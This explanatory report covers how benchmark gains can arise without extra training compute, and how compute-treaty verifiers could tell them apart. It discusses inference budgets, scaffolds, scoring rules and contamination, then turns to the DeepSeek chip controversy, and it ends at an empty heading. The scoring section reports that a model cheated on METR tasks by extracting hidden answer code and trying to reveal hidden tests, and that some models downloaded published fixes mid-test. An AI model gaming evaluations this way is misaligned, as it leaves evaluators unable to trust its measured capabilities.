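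The total cost of a test can also be a misleading measure of how much compute a model spends on each answer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a September 2026 test on small, unfamiliar games. With ARC Prize's standard software, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort for $38,166 and 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,098. Presumably it needed fewer moves when it thought longer about each one. With OpenAI's method of managing the model's context, it scored above 96% at every effort level.

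The price of a given benchmark score also falls quickly, by a factor of 5 to 10 each year according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). In an example from Epoch AI, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score in December. An expensive demonstration can therefore become an ordinary product within a year or two, and by then its cost no longer shows how the developer first achieved the result.

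### Comparing models at equal budgets

An observer can test for this kind of gain by running the old and new models with the same number of tokens per answer. If the rival changed only the token budget, the gain should disappear.

AISI's hacking tests show how large the mistake can be without that check. The tests measure a model's time horizon, here the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the leading models' horizon is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had estimated that the horizon at the smaller budget doubles every 4.7 months. An observer who compared an old score at 2.5 million tokens with a new one at 50 million could therefore infer about 13 months of progress even if the models had not improved.

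The check works less well when training has improved a model's use of long runs. AISI finds that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A comparison at one small budget would therefore miss part of a real improvement. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range.

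Suppose a rival's new model matches its old one when each spends 1 million tokens on an answer, but is far ahead when each spends 50 million. A larger budget alone would have helped both models, so the developer has probably changed the model or the software around it. Either a modest amount of reinforcement learning or a covert training run could produce that pattern, so the comparison doesn't show how much compute went into training.

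Two models can also use different amounts of compute to produce the same number of tokens. If the new model has ten times as many active parameters as the old one, it does ten times as much arithmetic per token. An observer who can use the model only through a website may not even know how many tokens it used, since the developer can hide the reasoning and run several attempts to produce a single reply.

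A gain from a larger inference budget can look like the result of a very large training run. Ord cites two older estimates, one from board games, that 1,000 times the inference compute is worth about 100 times the training compute. At that rate, a model trained legally with 10^24 FLOP and given 1,000 times the usual inference budget would perform like one trained with 10^26. The estimates predate reasoning models, and the exchange rate surely varies by task, but overestimating training compute even tenfold would make a compliant developer appear to have broken the limit.

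### Chips that serve customers

Leading developers already spend more on running their models for customers than on training them, according to Ord. A treaty that limits only training compute does not restrict the chips that serve customers, and their owner can redirect them at any time.

Suppose a company serves a model with 37 billion active parameters on 10,000 H100s, which generate text at 10% of their peak speed. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the fleet produces about 1.2 × 10^12 tokens a day. With 1% of that output, the company could use 50 million tokens on each of about 230 tasks a day. Customers would hardly notice, but the model would suddenly do much better on a test, or on a few hacking or research problems that the state cares about.

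The company could not do the same for every customer, because giving each one 30 times as many tokens would take 30 times as many chips or a much more efficient way of generating text. A sudden gain that appears in announced results but not in the public product is therefore quite consistent with the company having redirected chips. It is also consistent with the company having trained a stronger model and not released it.

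A large serving fleet makes an innocent gain more plausible, but it also makes a breach easier, because the same chips could carry out the covert training run. If they reached 35% of their peak speed during the run, 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in a little over three days.

### When answers become training data

A developer can also train a model on answers that took a lot of compute to produce. The developer has the model make 100 attempts at each problem, discards the ones that fail a check, and trains the model to produce the rest directly. With little compute per answer, the new model then scores closer to what the old model scored with a lot. The gain now remains when both models use the same compute per answer, because it is stored in the new model's parameters.

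As with a teacher's outputs, the parties have to decide whether the compute used to generate the training data counts toward the limit. In 12 days, the fleet in the example generates about 1.4 × 10^13 tokens, using 10^24 FLOP. If the company keeps the best 1% and trains the same model on those tokens once, the training takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

| What the parties count | FLOP | Position under the MIRI draft's ceilings |
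|---|---|---|
| Training on the kept answers | 3 × 10^22 | Below the post-training ceiling of 10^23 |
| The same, plus generating the kept answers | 4 × 10^22 | Below the post-training ceiling |
| The same, plus generating all the answers | 10^24 | Ten times the post-training ceiling |

It is unclear how the European Commission's rule on private synthetic data, which also counts discarded samples, should apply to answers that customers paid for. The company would have done the computation anyway, and it may not decide to train on the answers until months later. Counting all of this computation would put almost any large provider over the ceiling as soon as it trained on such answers, while counting none of it would let a developer generate training data on any scale by classifying the work as customer service.

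The parties could count generation only when the developer chose the questions, and leave out customer requests. Inspectors would then need records of who sent each request, and would have to watch for developers posing as their own customers.

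## Gains from scaffolding, better elicitation and changes in the test

A model's score also depends on the software around it and on how testers run and mark the test. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 in one scaffold and 99.9% in another on the same day. ARC Prize ran the same model both times, so the difference required no training compute.

### What a scaffold does

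A bare language model reads text and writes text. It can't run the code it writes or look anything up, and it loses whatever no longer fits in its context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once. A scaffold, or harness, makes up for this with ordinary software that runs a loop:

1. The program sends the model the task, some instructions and a list of tools, such as a search engine or a command line.
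2. The model writes either an answer or a request to use a tool.
3. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.
4. If the text has grown too long, the program deletes or summarises the oldest part, or saves notes to a file that the model can open later.
5. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of budget.

A calculator does arithmetic that the model often gets wrong, and saved notes let the model build on what it found an hour earlier. Testers can also improve the prompt, the text that sets the task, by adding a few solved examples or telling the model to reason step by step.

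Some scaffolds have the model write a plan before it acts. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on questions that require research and tools. On the harder questions, models made 22 tool calls per attempt in a simple scaffold without a plan and about 6 when they planned first. When a tool call failed, models still reached the right answer 38% of the time in the simple scaffold and 51% to 57% in the two more structured ones. Yet the extra structure often brought no matching gain in overall accuracy.

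### Measuring the gain in training compute

Improvements on different tests are hard to compare, so researchers often convert them into compute-equivalent gains. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced this measure and applied it to published results for five types of enhancement: tools, prompting, scaffolding, methods of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on better data.

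Ideally, a researcher would train plain models of several sizes, each as efficiently as possible, and find how much compute a plain model needs to match the enhanced one. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they usually looked for a small enhanced model that beat a larger plain one. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. It beat GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, on tests of facts, maths and dates, so the gain on those tests is equivalent to at least 20 times as much training compute. It gained nothing on translation, although one of its tools was a translator.

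| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting (reasoning step by step) | over 9 on many tests | none | 10× |
| Scaffolding (LATS, an agent that searches over possible actions) | over 10 on a programming test | none | 80× |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200× |
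| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | unchanged |

Most of the paper's estimated gains exceeded 5, and Epoch AI's summary gives 5 to 20 as the headline range. The one-time compute needed for these gains was typically under 1% of the original training compute. Toolformer's fine-tuning took about 10^19 FLOP, a thousandth of the amount that a developer would have to report under the MIRI draft. On a test where the gain is 20, an enhanced model trained legally with 10^24 FLOP would perform like an unenhanced model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

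Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single figure. Their estimate for step-by-step reasoning compared models from Google's PaLM family, the largest of which had trained on too little text for its size. That made extra compute look less useful than it is, and newer models gave much lower gains. The measure also gives huge values on tests where extra compute barely helps. For one model, fine-tuning combined with a vote among its answers produced a gain of 1,200,000 on a maths test, and they consider such results implausible. When a model can't attempt a task at all without a scaffold, such as running a chemistry experiment, there is no baseline to compare the scaffold with.

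As with training techniques, multiplying the separate gains would probably overstate the total. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns when a developer combines several enhancements for the same task, but they had too little data to measure the effect.

### Newer measurements

Estimates of how fast such enhancements improve are still crude. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal estimate by Anthropic that they add a further 3× in efficiency each year. Eli and Joel, who extended Davidson and colleagues' analysis for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, call their own estimates very rough and say better forecasts need experiments.

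Recent studies mostly report gains in percentage points, and their results seem to conflict. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the programming test SWE-bench Pro in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. On another programming test, the gap between scaffolds for a single model reached nearly 48 points.

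Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found a much smaller effect. They ran seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated runs unchanged to measure how much scores vary by chance. Four of the models attempted 445 programming tasks, and eight of the twelve comparisons between scaffolds on those tasks ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks, as did rerunning the same scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which compares three models in three scaffolds, attributes 0.3% of the variation in results to the scaffold and 2.7% to the model.

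Much of the conflict probably comes from differences in how good the worse scaffold was. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one. In their own runs, OpenCode trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because the model's replies hit a length limit and OpenCode didn't prompt the model to continue. Fixing a fault like that can raise a score suddenly, but refining a scaffold that already works does little. In another study they cite, 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold brought no significant gain with the model held fixed.

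Newer models may also need less help from scaffolding. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a set of programming tasks ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%.

A developer can also have a stronger model write the scaffold. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) tested this on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. Its accuracy rose considerably, and by more than when it wrote its own scaffold. As with distillation, a weaker model benefits from a stronger one, but here the developer doesn't train anything.

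### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so a player has to work out the controls, rules and goal, then clear several levels of increasing difficulty. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) explains that the score depends on how many moves a model needs on each level compared with people, and that later levels count for more. A model that forgets what it has learned about a game therefore does badly even if it reasons well.

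ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. During a game, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. This harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and replaces a long history with a summary, a step called compaction.

OpenAI had already tried both features in July 2026 on its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes on them, but had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction,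 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

For Astra, ARC Prize ran both harnesses itself, on games that it has not published:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort explains little of the gap between the two headline figures, although they come from different effort settings. Astra did far better in OpenAI's harness, the Provider Adapter, with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with the maximum. Longer answers can't explain the gap either. On games it solved in both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter and finished 3.66 times as fast, so an observer who checked only for a larger inference budget would not have found the cause of the gain.

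OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates" the test at 99.9%. Many outlets compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%, which was measured in a different harness (Standard). TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the comparison, including in TNW's own earlier coverage. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a gain of 55 points but well below the 92 that the mismatched figures suggest.

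ARC Prize now reports both results. It says the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a truly general AI should manage without special help. OpenAI prefers tests that match the way customers use its models. An observer needs the Standard harness score to judge how much a rival's model has changed, and the better of the two scores to judge what the rival can do with it.

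The same test conditions can suit one model better than another. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that discards this reasoning handicaps them. The Standard harness may have handicapped Astra less than Sol because Astra takes better notes. ARC Prize found that Astra recorded objects, rules and plans more precisely than other models, in a compact code of its own. Some of the 55 points may therefore reflect better note-taking under this harness's restrictions.

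Developers can go further and build a scaffold with the test in mind. NVIDIA reported in August 2026 that Claude Opus 5, running in the company's AVO agent system, cleared every level of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize, using its own harness, had measured the model at about 30%. NVIDIA warns that the two figures come from different settings and don't measure AVO's contribution. Results on public games are also a poor guide to results on new ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the test, reports that the same model in a handcrafted scaffold showed "extreme bimodal performance" between games the builder had seen and those the builder hadn't.

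### Latent capability

Sol scored both 13.3% and 38.3% with the same parameters, so the model already had whatever ability the second score reflects. Researchers call this latent capability, and they call drawing it out elicitation. *Schema* (2026), which tests another scaffold on these games, concludes that leading models can already understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use what they know.

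A model can show a new ability long after it was trained. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison in which GPT-3.5, using the LATS scaffold, beat its successor, GPT-4, on a programming test when GPT-4 had only basic prompting. Anyone who assumed that GPT-3.5 gained this ability when the score appeared would have looked for a training run in 2023, after OpenAI had already replaced the model.

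A model trained legally before a treaty's limit took effect could improve sharply three years later without further training. Inspectors who examine chip records for the weeks before the jump may therefore be looking at the wrong period.

The accused state can prove that a gain came from scaffolding by running an old model in the new scaffold and showing the same gain. This requires only inference, whereas proving that a new training algorithm works may take several training runs. But the state would have to reveal its scaffold, and the other parties would need a copy of the old model, or at least a trustworthy record that its parameters haven't changed.

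A scaffolded system can do some things that are not latent in the model. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained models to produce directly what a model of the same size had produced with a scaffold, and the trained models did worse. It also proves, under a standard but unproven assumption about the limits of computation, that a scaffold running a search can solve problems that a model answering after brief reasoning cannot. Whether a scaffold draws out a latent ability or adds a new one makes no difference to a limit on training compute, since neither kind of gain uses any. But testing the bare model can miss a dangerous ability that appears only with a scaffold. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise treating any measured capability as a lower bound and setting safety thresholds with a margin for later enhancements.

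### Changes in how testers score

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, gave Sol software tasks of various lengths to estimate its time horizon, here at a 50% success rate instead of AISI's 80%. Sol often cheated. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and on another its submissions contained code to reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) got a different result for each way of treating these attempts:

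| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that a time horizon of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. A horizon of 270 hours would be about 24 times as long. If time horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule makes a difference equal to about a year and a half of progress. METR regards none of the three numbers as robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. METR also suspects that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often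 a model cheats, so a small edit to the instructions could shift the estimate.

A faulty test can lower scores until someone corrects it. If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, and correcting the key raises its score to 100% without any change to the model. Grading software can also fail. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two scaffolds used a different version of a program from the one the grader used, which crashed the grader in 13 attempts.

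Scores can also change after publication. TNW reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch page for Astra and found that five figures had changed. Sol's score on ExploitBench, a hacking test, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell.

A score can also rise because of contamination, meaning that test questions and answers were in the model's training data. Suppose a model can solve half of a test by its own reasoning, and the developer's latest web scrape contains the answers to 40% of the questions. If the model memorises those answers and still solves half of the remaining questions, its score rises from 50% to 70%. The developer may not know this has happened. A model with web access can also look up the answers during the test. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in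 71% of attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

All-or-nothing marking can turn steady improvement into a sudden step. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model with an error rate of e per step completes (1 − e)^50 of such tasks:

| Error rate per step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 53% |
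| 0.625% | 73% |

The error rate halves from each row to the next, so the model improves at an even pace, but the score stays near zero at first and then climbs by 20 to 25 points at a time. With credit for each correct step, the score would have been 90% at the start and 95% after the first halving.

### One benchmark against an index

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply in 2026. In the Standard harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and Sol 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and Astra reached 62.7% in September. But Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on one scale, rose at nearly its usual pace. It went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with about 14 a year since late 2024. TNW reports that Astra and Sol both scored 61 on another broad index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

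Scores on a new and difficult test tend to rise steeply because every model starts near zero. The games in ARC-AGI-3 may make the rise steeper. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, so a small improvement in understanding can turn a failed game into a nearly perfect one. Developers may also have trained for this kind of puzzle. Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's gain, but The Decoder considers targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible causes.

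A leap on one test alone is weak evidence of a covert training run. A broad index is a better guide, but averaging can hide an important leap in one area, such as hacking. The companies that publish indexes also revise them. Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index with harder tasks soon after testing Astra, and an observer who compared scores from the two versions could mistake the change in the test for a change in capability.

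### Checks an observer can run

Before asking how a rival trained its new model, an observer can check whether the gain disappears under matched test conditions. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) argues that a score means nothing unless the tester also reports how much the scaffold contributed to it.

The observer runs the old and new models in the same scaffold, and preferably in several. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends this because the ranking of models can depend on the scaffold. Its estimates of agreement between scaffolds range from 0.15 on one web-browsing test to 0.85 on a test of reproducing research, where 1 means that every scaffold ranks the models alike. At least one scaffold should use the developer's own settings, although an observer without the developer's cooperation may not know them. Each run also needs repeating. Liu and Han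 calculate that with 45 tasks, testers would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, testers would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

Both models should again get the same token budget. Setting both to "high" effort isn't enough, because the label can mean different amounts of computation for different models.

The test should include fresh problems, written after both models finished training, and neither model should have web access. If the new model is far ahead of the old one on published problems but level with it on fresh ones, the likely cause is contamination or a scaffold built for the test. Testers should also read the transcripts for cheating and publish the score under each way of counting runs with cheating.

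**Several benchmarks.** The observer compares the gain with results on unrelated tests, including some that the rival had no commercial reason to train for.

Part of Astra's gain over Sol on ARC-AGI-3 remains after these checks. The gain falls from 92 points to 55 when both models use the same harness, but 55 points is far too large to be noise, and ARC Prize has not published the games. OpenAI had therefore clearly changed the model as well as the harness. On other tests, TNW reports that Astra hallucinated less than Sol and did better at long office tasks, but did worse at scientific programming and at reasoning over long texts. This uneven pattern suggests training aimed at particular skills more than a simple increase in scale.

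## The DeepSeek case: a suspected hidden cluster

In January 2025, an American technology executive said that the Chinese company DeepSeek secretly had about 50,000 banned chips. DeepSeek had just released models that rivalled the best American ones and said it had trained the main one on 2,048 chips. No compute treaty existed, but a treaty party could easily make the same kind of accusation about a rival. Outsiders could check whether DeepSeek's account of its training run was plausible, but nobody has publicly established how many chips it had.

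### The releases and the reported cost

Since October 2022, the US has barred sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China. Nvidia then made the H800 for Chinese customers. It computes as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The US barred sales of the H800 to China too in October 2023, so Chinese companies could legally buy it for only part of that year.

DeepSeek released V3 at Christmas 2024. In *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it listed the time that its 2,048 H800s had spent on the final run:

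| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total is not what DeepSeek spent. DeepSeek also said that the total excludes earlier research and trial runs. Gregory Allen told a House committee that there were hundreds of these earlier experiments.

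Some specialists noticed the figure at once. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, pointed out that Meta had used 30.84 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times DeepSeek's figure.

The wider public took notice only after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Within days its free assistant was the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store, and a sell-off wiped about $1 trillion off US technology stocks, according to Reuters' *US looking into whether DeepSeek used restricted AI chips from Malaysia, Singapore* (2025). Some press reports mistook V3's training cost for R1's. Fortune (2025), for example, wrote that DeepSeek had trained R1 for less than $6 million. DeepSeek did not disclose the additional cost of R1 until September, when it put the figure at $294,000.

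### Where the figure of 50,000 came from

On 23 January, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek's models were roughly on par with the best American ones. He also said that China had more H100s than people might think (Newsio, 2025). He said his "understanding" was that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of them and couldn't talk about it because of export controls, according to Wccftech's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs*. He gave no evidence for the number in his published remarks.

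Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, guessed that Wang was repeating a November 2024 social media post by Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Patel had written that DeepSeek had "over 50k Hopper GPUs". Hopper is a generation of Nvidia chips that includes the banned H100, but also the H800 and the much weaker H20, which Nvidia could still legally sell to China. If the guess is right, Wang reported a count of several chip types as a count of H100s.

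People also stated the claim more confidently as it spread. The Express Tribune wrote that Wang had "confirmed" DeepSeek's use of banned H100s, and that Elon Musk seemed to support him. Someone who had seen Patel's post, Wang's interview and Musk's reaction might have counted three sources, though there was perhaps only one.

Dario Amodei, who heads DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, made a more careful claim. Reuters quotes him as describing a fleet made up of chips that were never banned, chips shipped before the ban, and some that seemed "very likely to have been smuggled". The US Commerce Department began looking into the matter. Saleem reports in *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions* that Nvidia, which had sold chips to DeepSeek, said DeepSeek's work fully complied with export rules.

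People arguing about the case often confused two questions: whether 2,048 H800s could have trained V3 in the stated time, and how many chips DeepSeek had altogether. A company also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers, so DeepSeek could have owned 50,000 chips and still have described the final run truthfully.

### Checking the stated run

Epoch AI checked the run by comparing the computation it required with what the chips could have done. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

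6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek also reported that each trillion tokens took 3.7 days on the 2,048 chips, which makes about 55 days in all. V3's developers did most of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, at which Epoch AI took an H800's peak speed to be 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the cluster could have done at most:

2,048 × 1.5 × 10^15 × 55 × 86,400 ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

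The run therefore needed about 23% of the cluster's peak speed, which is achievable. If DeepSeek had claimed to use only 200 chips over the same period, those chips would have had to run at about 230% of their peak speed, which is impossible.

The percentage depends on the version of the H800. Epoch AI assumed a slower card, while The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* assumes a faster one. Stratechery puts the cluster's total speed at 3.97 × 10^18 operations per second, which would make utilisation about 17%. Both figures look low partly because they are shares of the 8-bit peak. As shares of the 16-bit peak, they would be about twice as high and close to the 35% in this report's earlier examples.

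Epoch AI found it more puzzling that the run had taken so many chip-hours. Its explanation is that mixture-of-experts models move a lot of data. V3's experts are on different chips, so the program must send 7,168 numbers for each token to eight experts in each of 58 layers. Over the whole run, that comes to about 10^20 bytes. Moving it at 50 gigabytes per second per chip, the likely speed of the network between servers, would take 11 days. That covers only the trip to the experts while the model makes its predictions. With the return trip and the parameter updates included, data transfer alone could have taken longer than the 55 days.

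DeepSeek's engineers reduced the delay by having the chips compute while data was in transit. They also sent each token to at most four servers and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage the traffic. Stratechery argues that such extreme measures make sense only for a company limited to H800s, which have slower connections. The measures are fairly good evidence that DeepSeek used H800s for V3, but weaker evidence about what else the company owned, since it could have designed V3 for its H800s and kept H100s for other work.

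### Why Llama 3 70B did worse with twice the compute

Some people doubted the figure of 3 × 10^24 FLOP because V3 seemed too capable to have been trained with so little compute. Meta had trained Llama 3 70B, a dense model, on about 15 trillion tokens. The same formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for that model, roughly twice V3's figure, yet V3 did much better on benchmarks.

Epoch AI attributes the difference to software progress. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with almost ten times as many parameters as Llama, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict more than one token ahead, and found that this improved its scores. V3 keeps a compressed record of earlier text, which saves memory when it generates answers. DeepSeek's experiments suggested that the compression improved performance too, but Epoch AI is unsure how far to trust them.

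Less is known about the training data. Epoch AI would not be surprised if DeepSeek's data was better. DeepSeek also trained V3 on reasoning from one of its own R1 models, and American companies accuse it of copying their models.

Suppose an observer had estimated the compute behind V3 by assuming that DeepSeek was only as efficient as Meta. Stratechery thought V3 appeared to be better than Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the observer would infer at least that much for V3. If DeepSeek's account is correct, that is about 11 times the true figure. Fitting Meta's 30.84 million chip-hours into 55 days would take about 23,000 chips, so the observer would conclude that DeepSeek had hidden more than 20,000 chips, solely because the assumption about efficiency was wrong.

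V3 was also roughly in line with the general pace of progress. *DeepSeek Debates*, SemiAnalysis's article on the controversy (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), notes that V3 beat GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. Cheaper models regularly catch up with older ones, and the article argues that the world noticed this time because the laboratory was Chinese. Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek trailed the leading American laboratories by about six months in software efficiency.

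### How many chips DeepSeek had

Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, which they noted was not the same as 50,000 H100s. According to heise online's *DeepSeek*, SemiAnalysis's total was about 60,000 chips, including 10,000 older A100s. High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that set up DeepSeek, had bought A100s in 2021, before any restrictions.

| Chip | SemiAnalysis's estimate | Peak 16-bit speed relative to an H100 | Legal sale to China |
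|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | about 10,000 | the same | Until October 2023 |
| H100 | about 10,000 | the same | Not since October 2022 |
| Other Hopper chips, presumably H20s | about 30,000, by subtraction | about 15% | Still legal in January 2025 |
| A100 | 10,000 | about 32% | Until October 2022 |

If the remaining 30,000 Hopper chips were all H20s, the 50,000 together had the computing power of about 24,500 H100s, roughly half of what Wang's claim implied. Some of the 30,000 may not have arrived, since SemiAnalysis describes H20s as on order. The chips were spread over several places, and DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading. SemiAnalysis was therefore not describing a single hidden cluster that DeepSeek could have used for one enormous training run.

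The estimate still gives some support to a weaker version of the accusation. DeepSeek could not legally have bought 10,000 H100s in China, though it might have used chips in other countries. But the number comes from analysts' research on the industry, and nobody has published an inventory that would confirm it.

SemiAnalysis put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. The server cost is almost 300 times the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for V3, but it covers a whole fleet that lasts for years and does many jobs, while DeepSeek's figure is a notional rent for 2,048 chips over about two months. Patel and colleagues called the $6 million headline figure wrong because people were using it as the total cost of the model.

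They also argued that DeepSeek had left R1's compute out of its paper because the figure would have shown that it had more chips than it admitted. DeepSeek later reported that R1's reinforcement learning ran on only 512 H800s, which, if accurate, doesn't fit that theory.

### Disclosures and accusations up to 2026

DeepSeek has kept to its account of the V3 run. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper on hardware by its engineers, again gives the number of chips as 2,048 H800s. In September 2025 the company acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, CTV News reports. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, it had used them for preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model. This confirms that DeepSeek had one of the chip types in SemiAnalysis's estimate, but not how many. It also shows that DeepSeek used other chips to prepare for a final run.

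Some American officials went further, telling Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of H100s after the export ban. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

In a January 2026 letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) recalled its April 2025 accusation that DeepSeek ran on restricted chips. The committee also cited internal Nvidia records according to which V3 needed only 2.788 million H800 hours. The sentence it quotes from those records matches one in DeepSeek's technical report word for word, so the records may not be independent confirmation of DeepSeek's account. Nvidia's staff had worked with DeepSeek and may have known the figure first-hand, or they may have copied it from the report.

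The next accusation concerned DeepSeek's forthcoming model. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that a senior Trump administration official said DeepSeek had trained the model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips. According to Arab News, the official thought the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia but would not say how the government knew. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove any technical signs of American chips and claim that it had used Huawei's, Virginia Business reports. An absence of such signs would therefore not show whether the accusation was true.

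Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, later wrote that he had found, through his own research, that Blackwell chips were behind the latest models of DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Even if he is right, his claims provide little evidence about V3, which DeepSeek trained in 2024.

The US government has not publicly settled whether DeepSeek has a hidden cluster. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Neither the approval nor the delay is a published finding about DeepSeek's chips.

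The lack of a finding may also reflect how the government handled such cases. Sources quoted in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* say that dozens of Commerce Department investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China almost came to a halt. A spokesman for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called allegations that Lutnick had interfered "completely false".

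### What openness could settle

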